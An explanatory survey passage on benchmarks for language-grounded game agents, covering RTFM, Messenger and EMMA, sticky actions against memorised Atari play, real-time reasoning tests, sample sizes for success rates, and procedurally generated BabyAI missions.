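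Two changes make the manual harder to read. In the groups variant, several monsters belong to each team and several modifiers beat each element, as in the goblin example, so the agent must check which member of each list is on the board. In the template variant, the program generates the manual and the goal from sentence patterns collected from people, so the same kind of fact can appear as "Gleaming and mysterious weapons beat cold monsters" or "Lightning monsters are weak against Grandmaster's and Soldier's weapons".

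Zhong and colleagues trained txt2π on these variants both from scratch and with a curriculum, in which the agent first learned the simplest variant. The table gives success rates on the training rules.

| Variant | From scratch | After the simplest variant |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 84% | – |
| Template sentences | 45% | 78% |
| Groups | 25% | 82% |
| Groups and template sentences | 25% | 52% |
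| Groups, template sentences and moving monsters | 23% | 40% |

The agent trained from scratch won 25% of games, no better than guessing, so it learned nothing useful about groups. With the easy start, the same model reached 82%. The 57-point gap is probably due to the reward and is unlikely to come from the second agent's longer training (150 million steps against 100 million). An agent that guesses in RTFM loses three games in four, and the −1 at the end doesn't reveal whether the item or the monster was wrong. The simplest variant has fewer ways to go wrong, so the agent can learn the chain from goal to monster to weapon there and extend it later.

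Adding the difficulties one at a time worked even better. An agent introduced to moving monsters, then groups, and then template sentences won 65% of games in the setting on the table's last row, instead of 40%. It won 55% of games with unseen rules. On the full game, which has a larger board, win rates were 61% with training rules and 43% with new ones. Human players can consistently solve the full game.

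*Feudal Reinforcement Learning by Reading Manuals* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) suggests that reading a manual like this was not too hard for the models of 2019. Its agent consists of a manager, which reads the text, and a worker, which moves. The manager works backwards from the goal, choosing the monster to defeat and then the item that beats it. The worker has no access to the manual and receives only the position of the object it should go to next.

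To train the manager, Wang and colleagues let an agent wander at random through many games and kept the games it happened to win. The last two objects it visited in each were the right item and the right monster, so they served as the correct answer for that game's manual. After training on 80,000 such examples, the system scored nearly perfectly on RTFM without a curriculum, more than 40 points above the previous best. The researchers made the task somewhat easier by giving the agent a list of the objects and their positions.

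The text in RTFM is not very difficult for a model that is given the right answer for each manual. txt2π struggled mostly with learning to read and move at the same time from a single reward of +1 or −1 at the end of the game. FOCUS showed the same problem in CrafText, where agents with a good plan still failed without a sensible order for learning its steps.

*Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) uses a modified version of RTFM in which the manual is the same in every episode and the monsters stand still. An agent could learn by trial and error which item beats which monster in this version, so a high score would be weaker evidence of reading than the same score on the original.

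### When the board and the manual use the same words

The names on RTFM's board are the same words that appear in its manual, which also limits what we can conclude from a good score.

A program could therefore choose correctly in the fanatical sword game by matching words, without understanding English. It takes the team name from the goal, finds the manual sentence that contains it, and looks in that sentence for a word that is also on the board, which is "goblin". The word next to "goblin" on the board is "fire", so the program finds the manual sentence that contains "fire" and looks for another word that is also on the board, which is "fanatical". It doesn't need to interpret "defeated by", because weapons always beat monsters in this game.

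RTFM tests whether an agent can follow a chain of references between the goal, the manual and the board. It doesn't test whether the agent knows what a word refers to, because all three share a vocabulary that already links words to entities. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (Nguyen and Lee, 2025) makes this criticism of later work on the benchmark, including Reader. This agent learns from the text to predict rewards and, as *Select-to-Act* (2026) describes, then searches through possible moves before acting. Reader can handle new games, but in Nguyen and Lee's view RTFM never required it to connect language to entities.

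A side experiment by Zhong and colleagues is harder for the word-matching program. Each game has one monster and three items, all labelled with letters, and a manual with rules such as "a beats b, b beats c, c beats a". If the monster is of type b, both "a beats b" and "b beats c" contain its letter, so the program can't choose between items a and c without using word order. An agent that ignores the text would win a third of these games. Models also did well on sets of rules they hadn't seen in training, and txt2π did better than FiLM and the convolutional network.

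### Messenger's roles

Messenger has simpler rules than RTFM, but linking its text to the board is harder. In each game, three of its twelve entities, such as a dog, a plane and a ship, appear on the board. One is an enemy, one has the message and one is the goal. The agent has to reach the entity with the message and then the goal. The game ends in a loss if the agent touches the enemy, or touches the goal before getting the message. The reward is 0.5 for getting the message, 1 for delivering it and −1 for losing.

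Hanjie and colleagues reassign the roles from game to game, and the board doesn't show them. One manual might describe the plane as the carrier of the message, the ship as the goal and the dog as the enemy. Another might swap the roles of the plane and the dog. The two boards look identical, but the agent should head for the plane in the first game and would lose by doing so in the second.

A text-blind agent picks the message with probability 1/3. If it survives that choice, two entities remain, and it picks the goal with probability 1/2. If it can always reach the entity it chooses, it wins 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 of its games, or about 17%. An agent that moves at random wins about 2% of games with moving entities.

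The agent can't raise this figure by trying things out, as a text-blind agent can in BabyAI, because the first mistake ends the game.

### Learning which word belongs to which symbol

Messenger, unlike RTFM, represents the entities on its board with arbitrary symbols that share no words with the manual. The agent has to learn which symbol stands for the plane before it can use a sentence about the plane.

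There is a way to learn many of the names without playing, by counting which words and symbols turn up together. Suppose the agent sees these three games:

| Symbols on the board | Names in the manual |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | thief, queen, ship |
| A, B, D | thief, queen, robot |
| A, C, D | thief, ship, robot |

A is the only symbol present in all three games, and "thief" is the only name in all three manuals, so A must be the thief. B is missing only from the third game, and "queen" only from the third manual, so B is the queen. The same reasoning identifies C as the ship and D as the robot. The agent has matched four symbols to their names without making a move or learning anything about what thieves or robots do.

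If three other symbols, X, Y and Z, always appear together, and their manuals always mention a mage, a sword and an orb, then all six ways of pairing the symbols with the names fit every game equally well. The agent can't find the right pairing by counting which symbols and names appear together, however many games it sees, so it has to interact with the symbols. If the manual says the mage has the message, and the agent touches X and gets a reward of 0.5, X is the mage, but if it loses, X is the sword or the orb.

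Hanjie and colleagues designed their training games so that six of the twelve entities appear in many different combinations, while the other six form two fixed trios (mage, sword and orb; bird, dog and fish). RTFM mixes its entities freely during training, so even if its board used symbols, an agent could learn the names by counting how often each name and symbol appear together.

To measure how well counting works, the researchers tested an agent that uses word counts to decide which symbol each sentence describes. In training with moving entities, it won 85% of the games with freely mixed entities but only 22% of those with the fixed trios, not much better than the 17% won by pure guessing. If the benchmark had contained only mixed games, this agent would have seemed to understand the text.

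Expert human players won 98% of Messenger's games, but they did not have to learn which symbol stood for which entity, because their board showed the first two letters of each entity's name. A language model that receives the board as a description in words also skips this part of the task. This matters for *SmartPlay* (2023), a benchmark for language models that includes Messenger.

### How EMMA reads the manual

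Hanjie and colleagues also designed an agent for Messenger, EMMA (Entity Mapper with Multi-modal Attention). For each entity on the board, EMMA searches the manual for the sentence that describes it and treats the entity accordingly.

The search uses attention, a way of computing a weighted average in which the model learns the weights. EMMA converts each symbol e into a list of numbers called a query, q_e. It converts each sentence i of the manual into two such lists, a key k_i and a value v_i. A language model with fixed parameters first processes the words. The entity's new representation, x_e, is then

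x_e = Σ_i γ_i · v_i, where γ_i = exp(q_e · k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q_e · k_j / √d)

Here q_e · k_i is large when the query and the key match, d is the length of the lists, and γ_i is sentence i's share of the average. Suppose that, after division by √d, the mage's symbol scores 4 with the sentence about the mage, 1 with the sentence about the sword, and 0 with the sentence about the orb. The weights are then about 94%, 5% and 2%, so x_e consists almost entirely of the value of the mage sentence.

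The researchers observed that the keys come to depend on words that identify the entity, such as "mage", while the values depend on words about its role, such as "enemy". EMMA then puts x_e on the board in place of the entity's symbol. The part of the agent that chooses moves therefore receives a representation of an enemy in one square and a goal in another, without having to identify them as a mage and a dog. It can learn to avoid enemies once and apply this in games where the enemy is a different entity.

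Messenger has three stages. In the first, three motionless entities stand two squares from the agent, and it only has to touch the right one. In the second, the entities can move and the agent has to fetch the message and deliver it. The third has five entities, including two enemies that impersonate the message holder and the goal. If the thief has the message and the mage is the goal, for example, there is a second thief and a second mage, which differ from the real ones only in how they move. The manual for this stage also contains an extra sentence that describes nothing on the board.

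The table shows the share of games won. In the test games, an entity holds the message or serves as the goal only where it never did in training.

| Agent | Stage 1, training | Stage 1, test | Stage 2, training | Stage 2, test | Stage 3, training | Stage 3, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| txt2π | 98% | 2.5% | 94% | 0.3% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Word counting | 84% | 66% | 69% | 41% | 1.4% | 2.7% |
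| EMMA | 88% | 85% | 95% | 85% | 22% | 10% |
| Given the correct sentence for each entity | 97% | 97% | 96% | 87% | 85% | 80% |

txt2π did extremely well in training and then lost nearly everything in the test. Its 2.5% in the first stage is much worse than guessing, since an agent that walks to a random entity there touches the right one a third of the time. An agent can only do that badly by having learned something false. Hanjie and colleagues conclude that it had memorised which entities played which roles. If the dog is never the goal in any training game, an agent can learn to ignore the dog, and in the test games this makes it avoid exactly the entity it should approach.

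EMMA's 85% in the second stage nearly matches the result of the agent given the right sentence for each entity. Hanjie and colleagues also checked the attention weights and found that, for each of the twelve symbols, EMMA put most of the weight on the sentence about that symbol. This includes the symbols in the two fixed trios, whose names EMMA can only have learned by playing.

EMMA is better at looking up a sentence than at reasoning from the rest of the manual. Deleting one random sentence from the manual in the second-stage test games reduced its success rate to 33%. In principle, a careful reader could infer the missing information, because there are three entities and three roles, so the other two sentences determine the third entity's role. But EMMA had never trained on manuals with missing sentences, so this is a demanding test.

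Every agent failed the third stage except the one that received the correct sentences. An agent that understands all the names and roles but nothing about movement knows that a thief has the message and a mage is the goal, but there are two thieves and two mages, so it chooses correctly 1/2 × 1/2 = 25% of the time. EMMA won 22% of the training games, about what such an agent would win, and only 10% of the test games. Hanjie and colleagues similarly concluded that EMMA finds the right group of sentences for each entity but can't use movement to choose among them. Human experts won 84%.

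### Messenger since 2021

Later researchers have attacked the two weaknesses that the 2021 results exposed, memorised roles and movement.

Peng, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Reinforcement Learning for Language-Conditioned Tasks*, tried to stop agents from memorising entities' usual roles. Their agent also replaces each entity with a representation built from the text, but training penalises an estimate of the mutual information between this representation and the entity's identity, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. If the mage's representation reveals only that it is an enemy in this game, the agent cannot learn that mages are usually enemies. The agent won 88%, 76% and 32% of the test games in the three stages, without a curriculum. Peng and colleagues also report better results than txt2π on RTFM, where the same memorising can occur.

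*Learning to Model the World With Language* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2024) introduced Dynalang, an agent with a world model, which is a network that predicts future observations, text and rewards. The agent learns to act by practising inside these predictions. Rewards in Messenger are rare, but there is something to predict at every step. A sentence such as "the mage is chasing you" is therefore useful to the agent even in a game it loses, because it improves the prediction of where the mage will be. Zhong, Mu and colleagues had earlier used a form of the same idea, training agents to predict the next state of the board from recordings of expert play before letting them learn from rewards. This improved results on new games in both RTFM and Messenger.

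Dynalang learned to win a worthwhile share of third-stage games, where EMMA and two general-purpose agents made little progress. But Lin and colleagues reported only its performance on training games, where txt2π had also looked strong in the earlier stages. When Nguyen and Lee retrained Dynalang with its published code and tested it on new games, it won almost none of them in any stage. They suspect this is because Dynalang has no explicit mechanism for matching a sentence to an entity.

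Nguyen and Lee's agent, LED-WM, combines a world model with attention like EMMA's. Its query for each entity includes the entity's symbol and movement. At each step, the agent computes the cosine of the angle between the direction from itself to the entity and the direction the entity is moving. The result is 1 if the entity is moving directly away from the agent and −1 if it is moving directly toward it. The attention can then compare this value with "fleeing" and "chasing" in the text.

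LED-WM won every test game in the first stage, 51.6% in the second and 35.0% in the third. Its second-stage result is well below the 85% that EMMA achieved after training on the first stage. The 95% that Nguyen and Lee's comparison lists for EMMA in the second stage is its success rate on the training games. All the second-stage training games have one entity that chases, one that flees and one that stands still, while a test game can have three chasers. LED-WM won 96.6% of other new games that kept the training mix of movements.

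One possible explanation is that the agent had learned to match sentences to entities by movement alone. In a game with a single chaser, the sentence about something "coming towards you" can only describe that entity, so the agent doesn't need to know its name. This shortcut fails when there are three chasers. Nguyen and Lee suggest a somewhat different cause, that their agent lacks Peng and colleagues' protection against misleading patterns in the training games.

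On the hardest stage, the best success rate on new games rose from 10% in 2021 to about 35% in November 2025. That is only 10 points above the 25% an agent could get by choosing between the impostors at random. The comparison is a little unfair to the newer agents, because they also have to dodge three enemies while they choose.

*Language-Guided World Models* (2024) introduces a related benchmark, MESSENGER-WM, which tests more systematically whether agents learn the separate parts of a description. It treats an entity's identity, role and movement as independent attributes. The training games deliberately contain misleading patterns. For example, the mage never stands still. The test games combine familiar entities in new groups, give them new attributes, or do both. In the games that do both, where a win is worth 1.5 points, LED-WM averaged 1.16, while the best earlier agent, which had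 learned from expert demonstrations, averaged 0.62.

### Floor tiles and household hints

*Zero-Shot Compositional Policy Learning via Language Grounding*, by Cao, Wang and colleagues, introduces BabyAI++, which adds coloured floor tiles with special effects to BabyAI. A "trap" tile ends the episode with no reward, a "sticky" tile takes three actions to leave, and others reverse the agent's controls. The effect of each colour changes from episode to episode, and the agent receives sentences such as "green tiles are trap". Certain pairs of colour and effect never occur during training. For example, green tiles and traps both appear, but green tiles are never traps.

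In a level where the agent picks up an object in a single room, an agent that saw only the image succeeded in 92% of training episodes and 86% of test episodes. An agent that used FiLM to read the tile descriptions succeeded in 94% of training episodes but only 70% of test episodes, fewer than the agent without text. Presumably it had learned that green tiles are safe, as they always were in training, and walked into the green traps in the test. An agent with an attention mechanism, which assigns a sentence to each square much as EMMA assigns one to each entity, scored 95% in training and 92% in the test.

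The manual adds little in this level because an agent can often walk around coloured tiles without knowing what they do. The manual made more difference in a larger level with nine rooms and three colours of tile, where the image-only agent succeeded in 49% of test episodes, FiLM in 59% and the attention agent in 74%. The test episodes include both familiar and new pairs of colour and effect, so these averages probably understate how much the new pairs hurt FiLM.

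Lin and colleagues' HomeGrid, a grid-world house in which the agent finds, moves and throws away objects, makes the explanations optional. The instruction sets the task, and hints arrive one word-piece at a time while the agent is moving. Some hints give an object's location. Others describe which action opens a particular rubbish bin, a rule that changes every episode. The rest are corrections such as "no, turn around", which the agent receives when it is getting further from its target.

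A HomeGrid agent can discover the information in the text on its own by searching the rooms and trying each way of opening the bin, though a wrong attempt may lock the bin for a while. The text saves time, which matters because the agent has 100 steps to complete as many tasks as it can.

Lin and colleagues found that Dynalang scored higher with each type of hint than with the instruction alone. R2D2, a standard agent that learns actions directly from rewards, benefited from corrections, but its performance dropped as it received more varied hints. The extra sentences were all true and relevant to the game, but they mostly acted as noise for R2D2.

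## Worlds that move and actions with uncertain results

In the harder versions of RTFM and Messenger, creatures move on their own. In some games, the same action can have different results on different tries. Researchers often call both kinds of game "dynamic", but moving creatures and uncertain results are separate properties that test different things.

A world is dynamic if its state can change without any action by the agent. A transition is stochastic if the same state and action can lead to different next states. In terms of the transition function T(s′ | s, a), a game is deterministic if each state and action lead to a single next state with probability 1. It is static if waiting never changes the state, so that T(s | s, wait) = 1 for every s. A game can be deterministic without being static, and vice versa.

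| | Each action has one possible result | The same action can have different results |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing changes unless the agent acts** | A room with a ball, where a step forward always moves the agent one square | The same room with an icy floor, where one step in ten sends the agent sideways |
| **The world changes by itself** | A guard who walks the same loop around the room, one square per turn | A monster that usually steps toward the agent but sometimes wanders |

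If a guard moves predictably, an agent can get past it by counting turns. On an icy floor, nothing changes while the agent thinks, but the agent can't be sure where its next step will end. In RTFM, a monster moves toward the player with 60% probability and otherwise moves at random.

A deterministic game can look random to an agent that sees only part of it. For example, the agent can't predict that a zombie will walk in from outside the agent's view, even if the zombie follows a fixed path. Random map generation isn't a stochastic transition either, because it happens before the agent's first move.

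Whether the rules differ between games is a separate question from whether creatures move. The simplest version of RTFM has new rules in every game, but its monsters never move, while CrafText has wandering creatures and rules that stay the same. Park and Kwon (2026), in *Multi²*, use "dynamic" even more loosely, writing of "dynamic environments, where each action changes the world state". By that standard, a room with a single ball is dynamic, because the agent can pick up the ball.

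### What chance tests

If a game is deterministic and always starts the same way, an agent can win by memorising a list of actions. The best-known case is the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games for testing learning agents. The games are dynamic; for example, the enemies in Space Invaders advance whatever the player does. But the console had no source of randomness, so the same button presses always led to the same result.

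*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes the Brute, an algorithm designed to exploit games in which the same actions always produce the same result. It records every sequence of actions it has tried and the score that followed, then replays the best sequence so far, occasionally taking a random action in search of a better one. One try is enough to know exactly what a sequence will score. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

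The paper's remedy is called sticky actions. At each step, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The table shows average scores with and without sticky actions for the Brute and for DQN, a neural network that chooses its actions from the screen.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
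|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute outscores DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders when there are no sticky actions. Adding them cuts the Brute's score by about 90% on both games but hardly changes DQN's. *Dopamine* (2018), which presents a software framework for this kind of research, reports that sticky actions usually lower the scores of learning agents but did not change the ranking of the two agents it compared.

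In a grid world, a fixed plan becomes less likely to succeed as it gets longer. If each of its n steps goes wrong with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the plan, the plan works with probability (1 − p)^n. With a 5% chance of disruption per step, a 14-step plan works about half the time and a 50-step plan works 0.95^50 ≈ 8% of the time. An agent that checks its position after each step and corrects its course can recover from its slips. It slips two or three times in 50 steps, and if each slip adds two steps, it arrives after about 55 steps.

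The assumption that one wrong step ruins the plan is too pessimistic for sticky actions, because repeating the last action does no harm when the plan calls for it again. If a 50-step plan changes direction ten times, only those ten steps are at risk, so with a 5% chance of a repeat at each step, the plan works about 60% of the time. Long straight corridors therefore offer little protection against memorised plans.

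Another option is to randomise the start, for example by having the agent do nothing for a random number of turns. The game is still deterministic after that, so an agent that recognises the starting position can replay a perfect sequence of actions.

In a language benchmark, the equivalent of the Brute is an agent that stores one list of actions for each instruction. It uses "go to the red ball" only to pick a list and never looks for a ball. Randomness makes this strategy fail, but it doesn't expose an agent that ignores the text and watches the board, since that agent can recover from a slip as well as any other. Only changes to the text can test whether behaviour depends on the words.

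Chance also lowers the best possible score. In a game that ends at the first mistake, even an agent that understands everything will sometimes slip into the enemy and lose. A fair evaluation therefore needs a reference score from people, or from an agent given the answer, under the same conditions.

### Telling two thieves apart

Movement can also give language something new to refer to, as it does with the identical figures in Messenger's third stage.

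Hanjie and colleagues illustrate this with a board that contains a dog, two thieves and two mages. The manual has six sentences, which call the thieves "crook" and "mugger" and one of the mages a "wizard". The agent has to reason roughly as follows:

1. The crook who is coming closer has the message, and the mugger who is rushing away is an enemy. Both words mean the thief, so the agent must approach the thief that is approaching it.
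2. The fleeing wizard is the goal, and the mage who can't move is an enemy.
3. One sentence places the goal with a dog that is running away, and another describes a motionless dog as an enemy. The dog on the board stands still, so the first of these sentences describes nothing in the game.

A single picture of the board doesn't show whether a creature is chasing, fleeing or motionless. The agent has to compare positions over several turns and allow for its own movement, because the distance to a motionless thief also shrinks when the agent walks toward it. The creatures move at half the agent's speed, so on some turns a chaser presumably looks motionless. A fleeing thief trapped against a wall would look the same.

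EMMA receives the three most recent boards, which should be enough to show a creature's movement. But it looks up sentences by an entity's symbol alone, so two identical thieves produce the same query and get the same mixture of the two thief sentences. The network that chooses the moves must then separate the mixture and match each part to the right thief. LED-WM avoids this by including movement in the query.

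Most of the benchmark's difficulty comes from reading. The agent that received the correct sentence for each entity won 80% of the third-stage test games, while EMMA won 10% against the same enemies. Avoiding and catching moving entities therefore accounts for at most 20 percentage points of lost performance, and nearly all the rest comes from matching sentences to entities.

Movement plays a smaller part in the second stage, where every entity has a different name. According to Nguyen and Lee, an agent needs to understand the movement descriptions to act well, but it doesn't need to match them to what it observes. For example, "The mage is chasing you" is useful to an agent that can already identify the mage by name. Hanjie and colleagues left movement out of about 15% of the second-stage training sentences. They couldn't do this in the third stage because the game would have become unsolvable.

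An agent also can't do all its reading before the game begins. Wang and colleagues' two-part agent has a manager that chooses its targets at the start, before anything has moved, so the manager can't distinguish figures with the same name in the third stage.

### RTFM's moving monsters

In RTFM, all the monsters move in the same way and the manual doesn't mention how they move, so movement can only make the game harder.

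Zhong and colleagues trained txt2π on the simplest version of the game, with and without moving monsters. It won 84% of games when the monsters stood still and 26%, about chance level, when they moved. Agents trained first with still monsters and then with moving ones won 85%.

This result points almost entirely to a problem with learning to play rather than with grounding. Moving monsters made the manual no harder to understand, and agents that had already learned to read it performed no worse when the monsters started to move. A beginner chased by monsters probably often loses before picking up an item, which doesn't help it learn which item was right. Harder manuals held beginners back in the same way, even when the monsters stood still.

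Movement did lower win rates when the manual was also harder. The table shows win rates on the training rules. All but the 84% are for agents that had first learned the simplest version.

| Manual | Monsters stand still | Monsters move |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 84% | 85% |
| Groups | 82% | 64% |
| Template sentences | 78% | 53% |
| Groups and template sentences | 52% | 40% |

Movement lowered the win rate in all three rows with a harder manual, though no single row is conclusive because the standard deviations over five training runs are between 8 and 24 points. These agents had 50 million frames to learn both the harder manual and how to deal with moving monsters. When Zhong and colleagues introduced movement first and groups afterwards, the win rate with both was 77%, close to the 82% for groups alone. This again suggests the order of learning matters more than any lasting conflict between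 reading the manual and dodging monsters.

Still, some losses are failures of control. In one game that Zhong and colleagues show, the agent correctly avoids its target because it doesn't have the right weapon yet, but the monsters corner it and it loses the fight. Weaker agents sometimes fled the monsters until time ran out. RTFM has no baseline agent that is given the right item and target, as Messenger does, so it is unclear how common such losses are. The comparison also can't separate the effect of movement from that of chance, because the monsters' 60% rule introduced both at once. Monsters that always stepped toward the player would have added movement without chance.

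### Does movement explain CrafText's low scores?

Volovikova and colleagues suggest that movement is one reason for the low scores in CrafText, where their best agent succeeded in 45% of training episodes and Dynalang in 15%. They write that combining complex instructions with a dynamic world may make learning much harder. They also list the dynamic setting among CrafText's greatest challenges, but there they describe it as following the same instruction "in changing visual and spatial contexts". That sounds more like a map that differs between episodes than a world that moves.

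This explanation is possible, but Volovikova and colleagues never tested a version of CrafText in which the creatures stay still, and several other explanations fit their results at least as well.

The agents may have had different amounts of practice, even though they all trained for 48 hours on the same type of GPU. PPO, the learning method behind the three better agents, can run a billion game steps in 12 hours. Dynalang has to train a world model with 281 million parameters, which is presumably much slower. Volovikova and colleagues suggest that Dynalang may have needed more training time.

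Dynalang had also done well before in dynamic environments. The CrafText paper's conclusion says it succeeded in static environments, but Lin and colleagues had tested it on Messenger, which the same paper classes as dynamic. Volovikova and colleagues also point out that DreamerV3, which Dynalang builds on, plays Crafter well, and Crafter has zombies. Agents can clearly learn to act in such a world, as C-VPT, the Crafter agent of Park and colleagues, also did.

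Scores also vary widely within the same moving world. The success rate was 0.9 on tasks involving trees and 0.01 on tasks involving coal. Creatures wander about in both, so movement alone can't explain the difference. A more obvious cause is that reaching coal takes more steps, although a longer task also gives creatures more time to interfere.

An experiment could separate the effects of moving creatures and random outcomes by using four versions of the game, with creatures frozen or moving and random outcomes on or off. All four would use the same maps and instructions, and every agent would train for the same number of game steps. The instructions would have to leave out creatures, since a frozen zombie is easy to kill. The versions with frozen creatures would also have to stop the agent from getting hungrier over time, because hunger is another change that happens without any action.

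This would show whether movement makes the game harder, but not whether it makes the language harder to ground. Testing the language requires a second agent in each version that receives the goal as a code instead of a sentence, such as the name of the checker function and its settings. Suppose this agent succeeds in 80% of episodes in the frozen world and 60% in the moving one, while the agent that reads sentences succeeds in 60% and 40%. Movement lowers both success rates by 20 points, so the problem is control. If the reading agent had instead fallen to 20%, its extra 20-point drop would be evidence that movement interferes with grounding.

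If a symbolic code replaces the manual, the agent has to be able to use that code easily. Hanjie and colleagues gave one Messenger agent a list of which symbol played which role instead of the manual. It won 89% of training games in the first stage but under 4% in the second, whereas the agent with the right sentence attached to each figure won 96%. A poor choice of code would make reading look easier than it is.

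### Worlds that don't wait for the agent to think

In RTFM, Messenger and CrafText, the creatures take a turn only after the agent has chosen its action, however long that takes. Volovikova and colleagues tested three language models on CrafText without training them, and cited the dynamic conditions when discussing the low scores. Slow responses can't have caused those scores, because the game didn't advance until the model had chosen an action.

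In recent studies, the world keeps changing while the model decides what to do. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on three games that move on after the model has had time to write a fixed number of tokens (word-pieces). If the model hasn't chosen an action by then, the game uses a default, such as continuing in the same direction. The paper compares a planning agent, which reasons with no time limit and then carries out several moves, with a reactive agent, which has to answer within each step.

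When Wen and colleagues cut the allowance from 32,000 tokens per step to 4,000, the planning agent's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one game of Snake, it was still reasoning about a position that the snake had already left, and it steered into a wall. Its plan failed, as a memorised one would, because it no longer fitted the state of the game. The reactive agent kept up with the game, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. An agent that ran both kinds of reasoning in parallel did better, scoring 0.58 under the greatest time pressure and 0.50 on the hardest games.

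*Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) comes close to the frozen-world experiment that CrafText lacks. Its 100 small visual games run at normal speed, in slow motion or with a pause while the model thinks. At the highest difficulty, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the games at normal speed, 48% at 16 times slower, 57% at 64 times slower and 75% with pauses. The tasks were the same throughout, so most of Astra's failures at normal speed came from lack of time.

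The results differed for weaker models. GPT-6 Luna passed 6% of games at normal speed and 29.8% with pauses, averaged over all difficulty levels, so it failed most games even with unlimited time. Two models can therefore have the same low score at normal speed, one mainly because it is slow and the other because of a mixture of weaknesses, and telling these cases apart requires the paused version.

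In one experiment, Aggarwal and Welleck gave Luna a manual for games with unfamiliar controls, describing the controls, the effects of actions and the rules of the world. Luna's pass rate at normal speed rose from 11.3% to 16.2%. The text helped, but a model could understand all of it and still be too slow to use it.

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates delays caused by long reasoning from delays caused by slow hardware. In addition to normal and paused time, it uses a clock that advances by one second for every 64 tokens a model generates, so a model that writes 640 tokens before acting acts ten seconds late on any hardware. With a high reasoning setting, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of 50 web and game tasks in paused time, 30% on the token clock and 14% in real time. In paused time, more reasoning improved the results of all six models compared. On the token clock,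 it lowered Claude's success rate from 44% to 30% but raised Kimi-K3's from 24% to 36%.

People succeeded 72% of the time in the game tasks, against 31.7% for the best model. But in the web tasks, which had long instructions and unfamiliar rules, people succeeded 7.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 52.2%. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark from Meta, extends the same idea to simulated consumer tasks, where events happen whether or not the agent acts.

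### How many episodes a score needs

A deterministic agent in a fixed, deterministic game gets the same result every time, so a single episode is enough to measure it. If the game, the map or the agent's choices involve chance, a success rate is only an estimate. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of independent episodes.

| Episodes | Margin at a 40% success rate |
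|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 400 | ±5 points |
| 1,600 | ±2.4 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many episodes. Comparing two agents takes more episodes than scoring one, because both scores are uncertain. Researchers need about 1,500 episodes per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 40% and 45%.

Many evaluations use far fewer trials. *CrafText* uses 50 worlds per instruction, which gives a good average over hundreds of instructions but leaves a wide margin of error for each one. Park and colleagues' lowest result for C-Steve-1, 79% over 100 episodes, has a margin of error of about 8 points. *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback* (2025) describes a Crafter evaluation with 10 trials per task. An agent that succeeds in all 10 could have a true success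 rate as low as 69%.

The formula also assumes that episodes are independent, but repeated attempts at the same task usually aren't. Tang and colleagues ran each task three times. The best success rate in real time was 44%, and the best share of tasks that a model completed in all three attempts was 36%. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance, that share would be about 9%. The models evidently succeed reliably at some tasks and hardly ever at others. Repeating the same 50 tasks therefore adds little information about how a model would do on new tasks, and the margin of error for new tasks stays near 14 points.

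For agents that learn by playing, results also vary by chance between training runs. RTFM's 84% is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 20 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 25 points however many test games each trained agent plays. The drop to 26% is too large to be explained by this variation. The recovery to 85% is less certain, because with so few runs, moving monsters could still lower a trained agent's score by 10 or 20 points without the difference being detectable.

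## Generated worlds and held-out tests

Sticky actions stop an agent from replaying a stored list of moves, but the agent can still memorize the game's levels because they stay the same. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much this matters with Procgen, a set of 16 video games without text. They trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, with each episode starting at the first level and continuing until the agent failed. The agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. Tests on randomly drawn levels then showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

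The usual way to prevent memorising is procedural generation, in which a program builds the worlds so that each episode can be new. A language benchmark can generate the map, the placement of objects, the instruction or the rules, and generating each one prevents a different kind of memorising.

| The program generates | Memorised behaviour that stops working | Memorised behaviour that still works |
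|---|---|---|
| A new map | Walking a fixed route | Treating each instruction as a code for one object |
| New object positions | Going to the usual spot | Picking the usual kind of object |
| A new instruction | Doing the usual task | Relying on rules that never change |
| New rules | Using the weapon that won last time | Relying on the manual's fixed phrasing |

A new map with the same rules and wording tests navigation more than language. An agent told to "go to the red ball" in a thousand different mazes must find its way through each one, but it only has to learn once what "red ball" means.

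### How BabyAI builds a mission

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues define a BabyAI level as a distribution of missions, each consisting of an instruction and a starting state. To create a level, they choose from a list of 13 skills, such as crossing a room, unlocking doors or understanding "put" instructions. They then write a program that generates only missions an agent with those skills can solve. The instruction must match the starting state, so a mission can tell the agent to go to a red ball only if the room contains one.

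BabyAI's published grammar can produce 2.48 × 10¹⁹ instructions. A description of an object consists of an article ("the" or "a"), one of six colours or none, one of four types of object, and one of four locations (such as "behind you") or none. That makes 2 × 7 × 4 × 5 = 280 descriptions. "Put X next to Y", where X can't be a door, gives 210 × 280 = 58,800 clauses, and the other three verbs bring the total to 59,360. Joining two clauses with "and" raises the number of instructions to about 3.5 billion. Joining two of the results with "then" or "after you" gives 2 × (3.5 billion)², which is the published figure. An agent that understands 280 descriptions, four verbs and three ways of joining clauses can in principle understand every instruction.

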